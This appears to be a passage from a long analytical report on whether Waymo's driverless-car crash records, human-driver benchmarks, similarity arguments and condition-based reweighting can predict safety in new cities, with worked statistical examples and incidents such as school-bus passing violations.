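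Most of that disagreement comes from the data on human drivers. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it stopped displaying results for police-reported crashes partly because California's police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The decision also removed a less favorable comparison from the page. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers had found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes, compared with an 80% reduction in injury crashes.

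But the IIHS data support Waymo's reason. In police records, 53% of human drivers' crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Drivers around San Francisco are unlikely to have so few minor crashes, so the police probably don't record many of them. Arizona also sets a lower threshold for property damage, $300 instead of California's $1,000. Both differences make human drivers in San Francisco look safer relative to those in Phoenix.

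When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, San Francisco no longer stood out. Waymo's rate was 82% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 76% lower in San Francisco and 78% lower in Los Angeles. These figures come from only 7, 5 and 2 crashes, too few to establish that the advantage is the same in all three cities. But they suggest that the 35% figure for San Francisco mostly reflects missing police records.

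The two sets of results also come from different periods, and Waymo's system was changing. In the IIHS data, Waymo's overall rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, although the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could be due to chance. About 31% of the Phoenix miles in Waymo's table date from before 2025, compared with 8% in Los Angeles and 3% in Austin. If newer software is safer, the gap in injury rates between Phoenix and Los Angeles would be wider than the table shows if both cities had used the same software.

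### How much of the variation comes from the benchmark?

Incomplete police records could also distort Waymo's injury benchmarks, which use the same 32% correction for unreported crashes in every city. But underreporting would have to differ greatly between cities to explain the gap between the rate ratios of 0.10 in San Francisco and 0.35 in Los Angeles. Even if the San Francisco police recorded every injury crash in their city, the Los Angeles police would have to miss about 71% of those in theirs.

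A smaller difference in police recording wouldn't be enough to explain the variation between cities. If the police recorded 85% of injury crashes in San Francisco and only half in Phoenix and Los Angeles, the statistic for a single rate ratio would fall from 59 to 18, which would still come up by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The benchmark for serious injuries also suggests that recording differences aren't enough, because it is 3.9 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and police are much less likely to miss a crash that leaves someone incapacitated.

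The choice of area matters more. Teoh and colleagues calculated human rates for whole urban areas, so their San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo's cars did not drive at the time. Waymo's county benchmarks, by contrast, lean toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The two approaches can be compared by taking out Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

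| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark uncorrected | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. If Waymo's 32% correction is applied to the IIHS rates, its latest crash counts show reductions in injury crashes of 72% in Phoenix, 65% in San Francisco, 66% in Los Angeles and 75% in Austin. A single rate ratio then fits all four cities well, with a test statistic of 2.2 on three degrees of freedom. This check is rough because the IIHS data stop in 2024 and do not cover Atlanta, but it shows that the apparent differences in Waymo's advantage between cities depend mostly on which human drivers it is compared with.

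Waymo's narrower benchmark is better for judging how its cars drive, because human driving on quiet suburban streets is a poor guide to the risks downtown. If the benchmark is accurate, the conditions Waymo's cars faced in San Francisco were more than three times as dangerous for human drivers as those in Phoenix, but the cars' injury rate was only about 18% higher. That would be strong evidence that the system copes with harder places. If the benchmark overstates the danger, the two cities differ less than they seem to, and similar results in both would be weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a harder city.

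The San Francisco benchmark also changes as the fleet moves. It was 7.91 in Waymo's online table in February 2026 and has since fallen by 15% to 6.71, probably because a growing share of the driving is in quieter parts of the Bay Area. A rate ratio for "San Francisco" therefore doesn't describe a fixed area. The mileage estimates used to calculate human rates can also be unreliable. In 2024, the official figure rose by 29% in San Francisco and fell by 18% in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues note these changes, which are perhaps due to an error.

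Insurance claims could partly answer this question, because drivers may file a claim without calling the police. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re have published two studies of liability claims. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, and the differences were nearly as large when the human drivers had recent car models. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the first study combined San Francisco and Phoenix, so its results don't show how much the two cities differed. Waymo's summary of the second study doesn't give results by city either.

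### Two systems in one city

For a short time, Waymo and Cruise both ran driverless cars in San Francisco, and California published their mileage. Chen and Shladover used these records to compare the two companies. Through August 2023, Waymo had 14 crashes in 0.99 million driverless miles, or 14 per million. Cruise had 44 in 0.73 million, or about 61 per million. Human Uber drivers in the city had reported 15.5 crashes per million miles in 2020.

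If both systems had the same crash rate, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a million. The comparison with Uber drivers is much weaker, because automated vehicle companies had to report every contact, while Uber drivers may not have reported some crashes. Chen and Shladover concluded that there was too little driving to judge whether either system was safer than humans. Most of the crashes were also minor, and the two fleets may have driven at different hours and in different neighborhoods.

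The IIHS study allows a comparison that leaves out the most trivial contacts. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars had 32 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, all before the company stopped driverless service in October 2023. By the end of that year, Waymo had 6 such crashes in 2.5 million miles. To match Waymo's rate, Cruise would have needed about 13.5 million driverless miles in the city, but Chen and Shladover found only 0.73 million through August.

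Good results for one system in San Francisco are therefore little evidence about another system there. No one outside Cruise can tell whether its performance was consistent between cities. It also had driverless crashes in Phoenix and Austin, but the IIHS researchers had no mileage data to calculate its crash rates. Nearly all the evidence of consistency is about Waymo. As of December 2025, only one company had published enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis, according to Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

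### How the operator's choices limit the evidence

Waymo chose the five areas, presumably starting with places it expected its cars to handle. The comparison does not cover snow or freeways, and Waymo describes the five only as major service areas. Waymo adds a city to the table once its cars have driven enough miles there for a statistical comparison. This rule is sensible, but it would leave out a city that an operator found too difficult and soon left.

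Operators also choose where to drive within a city. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the parts of San Francisco where an automated fleet drove during early testing had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense neighborhoods, and the human crash rate on the streets it used was more than 30% above the county's. The first million miles in a new city may therefore come from its easier streets, and a good early record would not guarantee good results after the service expands.

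Success in five cities would be weak evidence about other cities even if the five had been chosen at random. A system that could operate safely in only 55% of American cities would still succeed in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, five successes therefore rule out only a failure rate above 45%. Waymo chose its cities for its own reasons, so the failure rate among the rest could be higher still.

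Waymo's crash record reflects both its software and its process for approving new software, so it does not show how the same software would have performed in a city where the company had skipped its usual testing. Waymo argues that good results after deployment build confidence that the process will produce similar results in new areas. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

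## How do operators argue that a new area is like an old one?

A company that wants to open in a new city has no crash record there, so it argues that the city is similar enough to places where its cars already drive. Waymo published a detailed version of this argument for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix in 2022, but it has released much less about the cities it has entered since. The argument's main weakness is that a system can fail because of a difference between the cities that nobody thought to check.

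### The four steps of the argument

A complete argument from similarity has four steps. The operator

1. lists the attributes of an area that could affect the system, such as road types, weather and pedestrian density;
2. measures them in both the source and the target area;
3. shows that tests cover the differences;
4. limits its claim to the conditions that the old record or the new tests cover.

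For example, if the target city has trams and the source city had none, the operator can test the system around trams or keep its cars off streets with tram tracks. The second step reveals changes in the exposure mix, and the third addresses conditions the source fleet never encountered. None of the steps detects a change in a conditional rate when the cause of that change is missing from the list.

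HORIBA MIRA wouldn't accept similarity alone. Its report says the safety case for each deployment should cover the hazards of the actual route, and a significant share of full-system testing should take place on that route.

### Where the list of attributes comes from

Most of the list of operating conditions comes from standards. ISO 34503 and BSI's PAS 1883 both sort these conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and structures), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle's own motion). Using the same categories makes it harder for an operator to leave out an inconvenient condition and lets a regulator compare two areas line by line.

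But a list can make two very different cities look identical. In January 2026, Waymo sought approval from California's utilities commission for an updated passenger safety plan covering new territory, including San Diego and Sacramento. The ODD in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) covers all road types, speed limits and hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. Apart from the maps, the description is the same as the one California approved in March 2025, before the expansion, so the listed conditions don't distinguish Sacramento from San Francisco.

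Comparing how often conditions occur would distinguish the two areas, but only if the operator measures how often they occur together. Suppose two cities each have rain on 10% of miles and darkness on 30%. In the first, rain is equally likely by day and by night, so 3% of miles are both dark and rainy, while in the second it rains only at night, so 10% are.

### What Waymo has published about entering a new area

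According to Waymo (2020), the company decides readiness separately for each combination of ODD, use and vehicle. It reviews results from hardware tests, simulations and road driving, then applies "safety and engineering judgment". Outsiders can therefore learn what kinds of evidence Waymo considered but can't reconstruct its decision.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo prepared for driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The source area was Phoenix's eastern suburbs, around Chandler, where Waymo already ran a service.

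The team began with the scenarios they had used for Chandler and removed those that no longer applied. The new service would have no roundabouts or tunnels, and its highest speed limit would be 30 miles an hour instead of 45, but it would cross light rail tracks. The team measured the other differences using test cars with specialists aboard. There were 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians as in the suburbs, and scooter and skateboard riders sped past at close range 17 times as often. In San Francisco, a crowd of more than 20 people was 50 times as likely. The team then added scenarios for these conditions, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked truck into the car's path.

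The final set had more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, each an emergency caused by another road user. Waymo compared its system with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, which is a demanding standard because real drivers look away. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake.

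Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and type of road user. In every group, the system had to do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and serious injuries, so good results with cars could not make up for bad results with cyclists. The system passed, although the paper does not give the scores for each group.

Passing the scenarios shows competence in a wide range of emergencies, but it doesn't predict a crash rate, because they aren't weighted by how often they occur. Waymo used the pedestrian counts to decide which scenarios to add, not to estimate how many more crashes to expect.

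For newer cities, Waymo mostly describes its process. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operations in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The company says it compares its driving in each city with "a proven baseline" and adjusts the software for local nuances, which "are becoming fewer with every city". The announcement doesn't define the baseline or give any counts. In the California filing, Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments" and describes its validation process as thorough, but gives no results.

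| Step | San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, 2022 | Newer cities, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List the attributes | A table of differences from Chandler | In California, one list for the whole territory, plus maps |
| Measure them | Pedestrians, crowds, scooters, street parking | No published measurements |
| Test the differences | Over 13,000 scenarios and a stated pass rule, but no scores by group | A validation process, with no published criteria or results |
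| Limit the claim | Speed limits up to 30 mph, no freeways | In California, everything except widespread snow or ice |

Waymo may well have done the same work for the newer cities as for San Francisco, but a regulator relying on the public record would have to take the middle two steps on trust.

### Measuring how well tests represent a city

The second and third steps could be more exact if operators measured how closely their tests match the driving in the target area. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to do this. The analyst divides driving into joint conditions, such as "rain, city street, night", and compares each condition's share of the tests, *s*, with its share of driving in the TOD, *t*. The total variation distance between the two is

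**D = ½ × Σ |s − t|**

D runs from 0, when the shares match exactly, to 1, when the tests and the driving have no conditions in common. If 80% of tests are on quiet streets by day and 20% are on dense streets at night, but the real driving is 40% and 60%, then D = ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The share of any group of conditions differs by at most D between the tests and the driving. The paper also uses a distance measure from information theory.

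The true shares in a new city are uncertain, so the method combines a prior guess with observations. If the guess counts for as much as *n₀* observations and the analyst has *n* real ones, then

**estimated share = (n₀ × guessed share + count in that condition) / (n₀ + n)**

Suppose an analyst guesses that 10% of driving will be on rainy nights, then finds 2 rainy-night trips in a sample of 100. Giving the guess a weight of 5 yields an estimate of 2.4%, and a weight of 20 yields 3.3%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate D at both ends of a range of weights and report the resulting interval. In their example, this interval reflects only uncertainty about the weight and leaves out sampling error, which is often larger. With 2 rainy-night trips in 100, a 95% interval for the true share is about 0.2% to 7%.

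The paper's example uses 1,600 invented test scenarios covering 32 combinations of conditions, with deliberately more bad weather, darkness and heavy traffic than in ordinary driving. D comes out between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which the paper interprets as showing that the tests are highly representative. But D is almost proportional to the weight given to the prior guess, so it would be close to zero if the guess had no weight. That result would be expected if the "observed" driving had the same mix of conditions as the tests. Comparing the tests directly with the paper's baseline traffic mix gives a distance of about 0.11, more than 20 times the highest published value. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is not evidence that a test set skewed toward hard conditions resembles ordinary driving.

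Even an accurate D is a poor measure of danger, because it treats all conditions alike. If a city has snow on 5% of its miles and the tests have none but otherwise match it perfectly, the distance is only 0.05. That much snow could still more than double the city's crash rate, as in the earlier example. A small distance is also not always desirable, because testers looking for faults have good reason to oversample rare emergencies. The measure is most useful as a check on the second step, because the individual differences |s − t| show which conditions the tests neglect.

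### School buses and closed lanes

The strongest objection to these arguments is that people judge similarity on the attributes they thought to list, and a failure may depend on one they didn't. Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best-documented case in which local practice mattered.

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to load or unload children. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation the next month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By early December, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars (Michigan Public, 2025), and Waymo announced a software recall.

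The problem continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes one later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road with two through lanes each way. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, and nobody crashed.

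Texas law requires oncoming drivers to stop on a road like that one. California's vehicle code exempts them when the road has two or more lanes in each direction. The law could therefore require opposite behavior on two physically identical streets, so a list of roads, weather and traffic also needs to include local law. Nobody has shown that this difference caused the violations in Austin, and the car did initially stop.

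Cities also detect violations differently, so a city may have no reports simply because its buses have no cameras. According to Education Week (2026), the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations around its buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman attributes the Austin reports mainly to the automated enforcement cameras on the district's buses, whereas reports in Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car.

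Koopman also asks whether the fault was new in the fall of 2025 or had been there all along. If it was new, the earlier miles were driven by software that behaved differently. If it was old, Austin may have been similar to the earlier cities, and the cameras revealed a fault that Waymo's cars had everywhere. The similarity argument would then have been right about the cities but still falsely reassuring, because the record from the earlier cities counted crashes, and an illegal pass usually doesn't cause one.

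Closed freeway lanes are a less local example. Waymo's California ODD includes freeways, but driving on a freeway with a lane coned off for construction is a different problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight cases of Waymo cars entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026. Waymo updated its software on November 6, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. It has since recalled over 4,400 vehicles. An operator could put "freeway" on its list, test many freeway scenarios and still miss the problem with closed lanes.

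### Does staged entry find what the list misses?

Operators can reply that they don't rely on the list alone. Waymo enters a city in stages, and each stage could expose a difference nobody predicted. Waymo said in 2023 that specialists first drive the cars manually, then supervise autonomous driving and flag local quirks, while engineers test the system in a virtual replica of the city. In its 2026 announcement of four more cities, Waymo described putting employees in the driverless cars before the public. Quartz (2026) reported that, for Denver, Waymo also trained the software in winter conditions in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

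Kusano and colleagues provide the best evidence that supervised driving works. Before the San Francisco and downtown Phoenix launches, they reviewed 419 events in which a specialist had taken over from the car. In each event, a simulation suggested that the car would otherwise have collided with a road user who had done something surprising. The scenario database did not cover 106 of these events (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spots or driveways in ways the team had not anticipated. Waymo added new scenarios as a result.

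This is also evidence against relying on a list. A well-resourced team compared the areas carefully, using crash databases and its own measurements, and still missed a quarter of the emergencies that came up in test driving. The paper doesn't include a second review, which could have shown how many gaps remained after the additions.

Like other mile-based testing, supervised driving tends to miss faults in rare situations. In 100,000 test miles, a fleet has an 86% chance of encountering a situation that arises once every 50,000 miles, but only a 10% chance of encountering one that arises once in a million. If the system mishandles the more common situation one time in ten, the chance of seeing a failure in those miles falls to 18%. The January incident might have been especially hard to catch this way, because the car stopped correctly and the error came from a remote assistant. A specialist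 in the driver's seat would probably have intervened or answered the question correctly.

In Austin, staged entry did not prevent the violations. Waymo's cars had driven about 600,000 miles there without a human driver by the end of 2024, and the district's reports date from the 2025–26 school year. Either Waymo missed the problem in the earlier stages, found it and didn't fix it, or introduced it in a later software change. In the last case, an operator would have to repeat part of its local testing after major updates.

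Finding a gap also doesn't guarantee closing it. Five of the first 19 Austin violations came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place, according to School Bus Fleet. Talk1370 reported another on March 25, 2026. In November, the regulator began reviewing whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Coglianese (2026) in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer break, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

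Waymo's claim that local nuances are becoming fewer could be tested if the company published, for each new city, how many serious events its supervised cars had per thousand miles and what share of those events its scenarios had failed to cover. If that share fell from 25% to 2% over ten cities, that would be good evidence that the eleventh would bring few surprises. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for, but press reports like this can't settle the question, because a growing fleet would have more such encounters even if they were becoming rarer per mile.

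## Can crash rates measured by condition be reweighted to a new city?

Waymo used its pedestrian and crowd counts for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix only to choose test scenarios. An analyst could also predict a crash rate for a new city by averaging the system's rates in each driving condition, weighted by that condition's share of driving in the new city. This corrects for a different mix of conditions but makes the estimate less precise. It can't correct for the same conditions being more dangerous in the new city, and such differences are common and often large in human crash data.

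### Reweighting step by step

The analyst

1. divides the source area's driving into conditions that don't overlap, which statisticians call stratification;
2. divides the crashes in each condition by the miles in it, to get the conditional rates;
3. estimates each condition's share of miles in the target area, from traffic counts, weather records and the planned service area;
4. multiplies each conditional rate by the target share and adds up the results.

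If a condition has *c* crashes in *m* million source miles and makes up a share *q* of the target area's miles, then

**predicted target rate = Σ q × c / m**

In an invented example, a fleet has had 31 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.62 per million. The target city has more dense streets and more rain. The first two rows of the table cover dry weather only so that the conditions don't overlap.

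| Condition | Source miles | Crashes | Rate per million miles | Target share | Share × rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterials | 35 million | 14 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.120 | 0.0010 |
| Dense streets | 12.5 million | 12 | 0.96 | 55% | 0.528 | 0.0232 |
| Rain | 2.5 million | 5 | 2.00 | 15% | 0.300 | 0.0180 |
| Total | 50 million | 31 | 0.62 | 100% | 0.948 | 0.0423 |

The predicted rate is about 0.95, which is 53% higher than the source rate, although the system drives no worse in any condition.

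The prediction depends on two assumptions, which *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states formally for road tests. The first, called overlap, is that the source fleet has driven in every condition that occurs in the target area, which anyone can check. The second is that the crash rate in each condition is the same in both areas, which the source record alone can't confirm, however long it is.

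Rates can fail to carry over because a condition is too broad. Suppose the rate of 2.0 in rain is an average of 1.5 on arterials, where 80% of the source's rainy miles were, and 4.0 on dense streets. If the target city's rainy miles reflect its own mix of streets, about 65% of them are on dense streets. The city's rate in rain is then about 3.1, and its overall rate is 1.12 instead of 0.95. An analyst could fix this by splitting rain into two conditions, but rain on dense streets would have only half a million source miles.

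The new city's mix of conditions is also an estimate. If the share of rainy miles could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, with arterials making up the difference, the prediction ranges from 0.87 to 1.03.

### What the source miles are worth

Reweighting relies heavily on conditions that were rare in the source area, so the prediction is less precise than 50 million miles would suggest. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so an analyst can estimate the variance of a count of *c* crashes as *c*. Dividing the count by *m* divides its variance by *m*², and multiplying by the target share multiplies it by *q*². Adding up the conditions gives

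**variance of the prediction = Σ q² × c / m²**

In the example, the variance is 0.0423, the total of the table's last column. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.21, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.35 for the target rate.

Now suppose the fleet had instead driven *M* million miles in the target city, at a true rate of *R*. The variance of the measured rate would be *R* / *M*. Setting this equal to the variance of the prediction gives

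**M = R / variance = 0.948 / 0.0423 ≈ 22 million miles**

The 50 million source miles therefore have an effective sample size of about 22 million target miles, provided both assumptions hold. The effective sample size can't be lower than the source mileage divided by the largest ratio of target share to source share for any condition. Rain has the largest ratio here, at 3, because it accounts for 15% of target miles and 5% of source miles. The effective sample size is therefore at least about 17 million miles.

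Rain accounts for 5% of the source miles but 43% of the variance. If the fleet drove another 2.5 million miles in rain at the same crash rate, the record would be equivalent to about 6 million more target miles. Driving the same distance on arterials would add fewer than 40,000 target miles. So an operator that plans to enter a rainy city gains much more evidence from driving in rain in its current area than from adding ordinary miles.

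A simpler formula needs no crash data, so an operator can use it for planning. It divides the source miles by Σ *q*² / *p*, where *p* is the condition's share of source miles, and gives 28 million miles in the example. That figure is too optimistic here because the conditions that gain weight also have the highest crash rates.

When a condition has no crashes, the formula treats its rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. If the fleet had been lucky and had no crashes in rain, the whole record would appear to be worth more, about 27 million target miles. But 2.5 million miles without a crash are compatible with a rate of up to 1.2 crashes per million miles. Conditions without crashes are unavoidable for severe outcomes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would average about nine in each of 20 conditions, but its three serious crashes would leave at least one condition without any, even if there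 were only four.

Reweighting can also increase the expected squared error when the source record is short. Lu and colleagues show that it reduces this error only if the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. If the invented rates are the true ones, that requires more than about 14 million source miles. With fewer, the unadjusted source rate would have a smaller expected squared error, but it would also be too low on average. For a safety claim, the reweighted prediction, reported with its interval, is therefore still the better choice, even though it is noisier.

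Lu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, do not need to name the conditions in advance. They train a neural network to summarize each recorded driving scenario as a short list of numbers, then train a second program to predict which of two data sets a scenario came from. When the predictions are clearly better than chance, they reweight the scenarios, capping the weight of each one. On real road-test data, this reduced one error from 4.21% to about 0.63% and another from 6.49% to about 0.97%. The method needs recordings from both areas, so an operator could use it only after some test driving in the new city. It also works only if the summaries retain whatever affects the outcome, which is the carry-over assumption again.

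### Reweighting human crash rates to where Waymo drives

The main published use of reweighting in this field concerns human drivers. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) estimated what the human crash rate would be if people drove in the same parts of a county as Waymo's cars. They started from the county-wide rates in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They divided each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers, calculated the human crash rate in each cell, and weighted the cells by Waymo's miles instead of everyone's.

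The study used 2022 police-reported crashes and 21.9 million driverless miles through June 2024. In San Francisco, the human rate of police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The table gives this factor for each outcome.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Maricopa County (Phoenix) | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
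| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag, any vehicle | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or worse | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Benchmarks therefore rose by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County. In Los Angeles, the changes ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise. The 7% fall was for fatal crashes, which are so rare that the estimate's 90% interval runs from a 28% fall to a 15% rise.

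The correction also changes as a service grows. Waymo's first driverless fleet in Arizona drove only in Chandler and had a factor of 1.01 for police-reported crashes, which means its streets were about as risky as the county average. The later fleet also covered downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale, and its factor was 1.14, so a record labeled "Phoenix" combines at least two exposure mixes.

This reweighting was done under unusually good conditions. Human drivers go almost everywhere, so only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles were in cells without traffic data. Each cell's human crash rate was also applied only to driving in that same cell. An operator using its own Phoenix crash rates to estimate crashes in Denver would have neither advantage. Chen and colleagues have shown that the exposure mix matters a good deal even within one county, but they have not shown that conditional rates hold in another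 city.

Even within a county, the cell size is a compromise. Smaller cells would separate busy streets from quiet ones, but police records often give imprecise crash locations and the traffic data omit many local roads. Larger cells would move each cell's rate toward the county average and shrink the correction. Within a cell, Waymo's cars may also use different streets from local drivers, and the method can't detect this.

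Time of day matters too. In San Francisco, 40.5% of Waymo's miles were between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% of human miles. Reweighting by time alone raised the human rate by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time together, and multiplying the two corrections would be wrong if nighttime driving is especially dangerous in particular neighborhoods.

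Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later adjusted for place, hour and day together, using detailed traffic data from the company Inrix. They found that human drivers with Waymo's mix of all three would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall average, depending on the outcome. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, human rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the average. Those hours make up 1.5% of weekly human mileage, but Waymo's share is about four times as large, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

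Waymo now applies the map-cell method to all the human benchmarks on its safety page. It doesn't adjust them for time of day, because the traffic data it uses are annual averages. Its cars drive more at night than people do, so the benchmarks are probably too low and understate Waymo's advantage. The company publishes its miles by map location, so other researchers can repeat the calculation or try different cells.

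### From miles to scenarios

Reweighting can also use individual events on the road instead of miles. For each type of event, such as another car cutting in, an analyst estimates how often it happens in the target city and how likely the system is to crash when it does. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, add the severity of the outcome:

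**risk = sum over scenarios of (frequency × crash probability × severity)**

Suppose a fleet in the source city meets 40 tight cut-ins per thousand miles and crashes in one of every million tight cut-ins. Its rate is then 0.04 such crashes per million miles. If the target city has 100 tight cut-ins per thousand miles, the predicted rate there is 0.10 per million miles.

Cut-ins are much more common than crashes, so test cars can measure their frequency in a new city within weeks. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) measures how often a scenario occurs by tagging driving recordings with activities such as braking and lane changes, searching for the combination that defines the scenario, and counting the matches per hour. The recordings have to come from the conditions in the system's operational design domain (ODD). Existing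 scenario databases usually cover one region or country, which is why Op den Camp and de Gelder support European projects to link them.

However, a simple count can miss the dangerous cases. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) describes a cut-in by the gap between the cars and how fast that gap is changing. Crashes happen when the gap is small and closing quickly, which is very rare in ordinary traffic. Two cities could have the same number of cut-ins per hour but very different numbers of dangerous ones. The analyst therefore has to know how often the dangerous cases occur, and these take the longest to count because they are so rare.

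Analysts define scenarios precisely in the hope that crash probabilities will transfer better between cities. A car that cuts in ten meters ahead while braking hard poses much the same problem in Phoenix as in Atlanta. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) uses a very simple case, a car on a straight road that has to stop for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions is the probability of hitting an object times the expected number of objects. If a new road has twice as many objects, the analyst can double the result and reuse the analysis of the car's sensors and brakes. But this works only if the objects on both roads are equally easy to see, and a dark tire at dusk is harder to see than a white box at noon, even though both count as stationary objects.

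The crash probabilities usually come from simulation, and in more ambitious versions much of the traffic does too. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a simulated traffic environment from recordings of ordinary driving in a particular ODD. Crashes would be too rare in it, so they make dangerous behavior more common and then correct for this with the same arithmetic used to reweight to a new city. If the simulator makes a dangerous maneuver 1,000 times as frequent as in reality, a crash that follows from it counts as one thousandth of a crash.

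The frequencies are still specific to a place. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) checks the simulated human crash rate against Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. A good match in Michigan would not establish that the simulator reproduces traffic in Atlanta. An analyst would need recordings and crash data from Atlanta to run the same check there.

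The frequency of each condition can also change within a single city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 14% of a city's scenarios are adverse in the colder half of the year and 9% in the warmer half. If the system were ten times as likely to fail in an adverse scenario as in any other, its overall failure rate would be 20% lower in the warmer half.

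Taking scenario frequencies from human driving creates a further problem, because how often a car meets a scenario depends partly on how that car drives. A cautious system that leaves a large gap ahead may have more cars cut in front of it than a human driver would. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises this objection to an earlier risk calculation that counted scenarios while experienced people drove a fixed route. Liu and colleagues address the problem by letting the simulated traffic react to the system under test. Crash rates per mile avoid it in the source area, since they already include the effect of the system's driving on what it encounters.

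### Do conditional rates carry over between places?

Road engineers have tested this assumption on human drivers for years. The Highway Safety Manual, a standard American reference, contains models that predict crashes on a stretch of road from its length, traffic and design. Depending on the type of road, the design features include lane width, curves, gradients, driveways and lighting. Researchers fitted the models to data from only a few states, so the manual advises other states to calculate a local correction:

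**calibration factor = crashes observed at local sites / crashes predicted for those sites**

This comes close to a direct test of the carry-over assumption. The model has already accounted for traffic and design, so if conditional rates were the same everywhere, every factor would be near 1. The National Academies' *Calibration and Development of State-DOT-Specific Safety Performance Functions* (2024) collects the results of state studies, including these:

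| Place | Roads | Calibration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Rural roads and intersections | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Arizona | Rural two-lane roads | 1.08 |
| Alabama | Rural four-lane divided roads | 1.10 |
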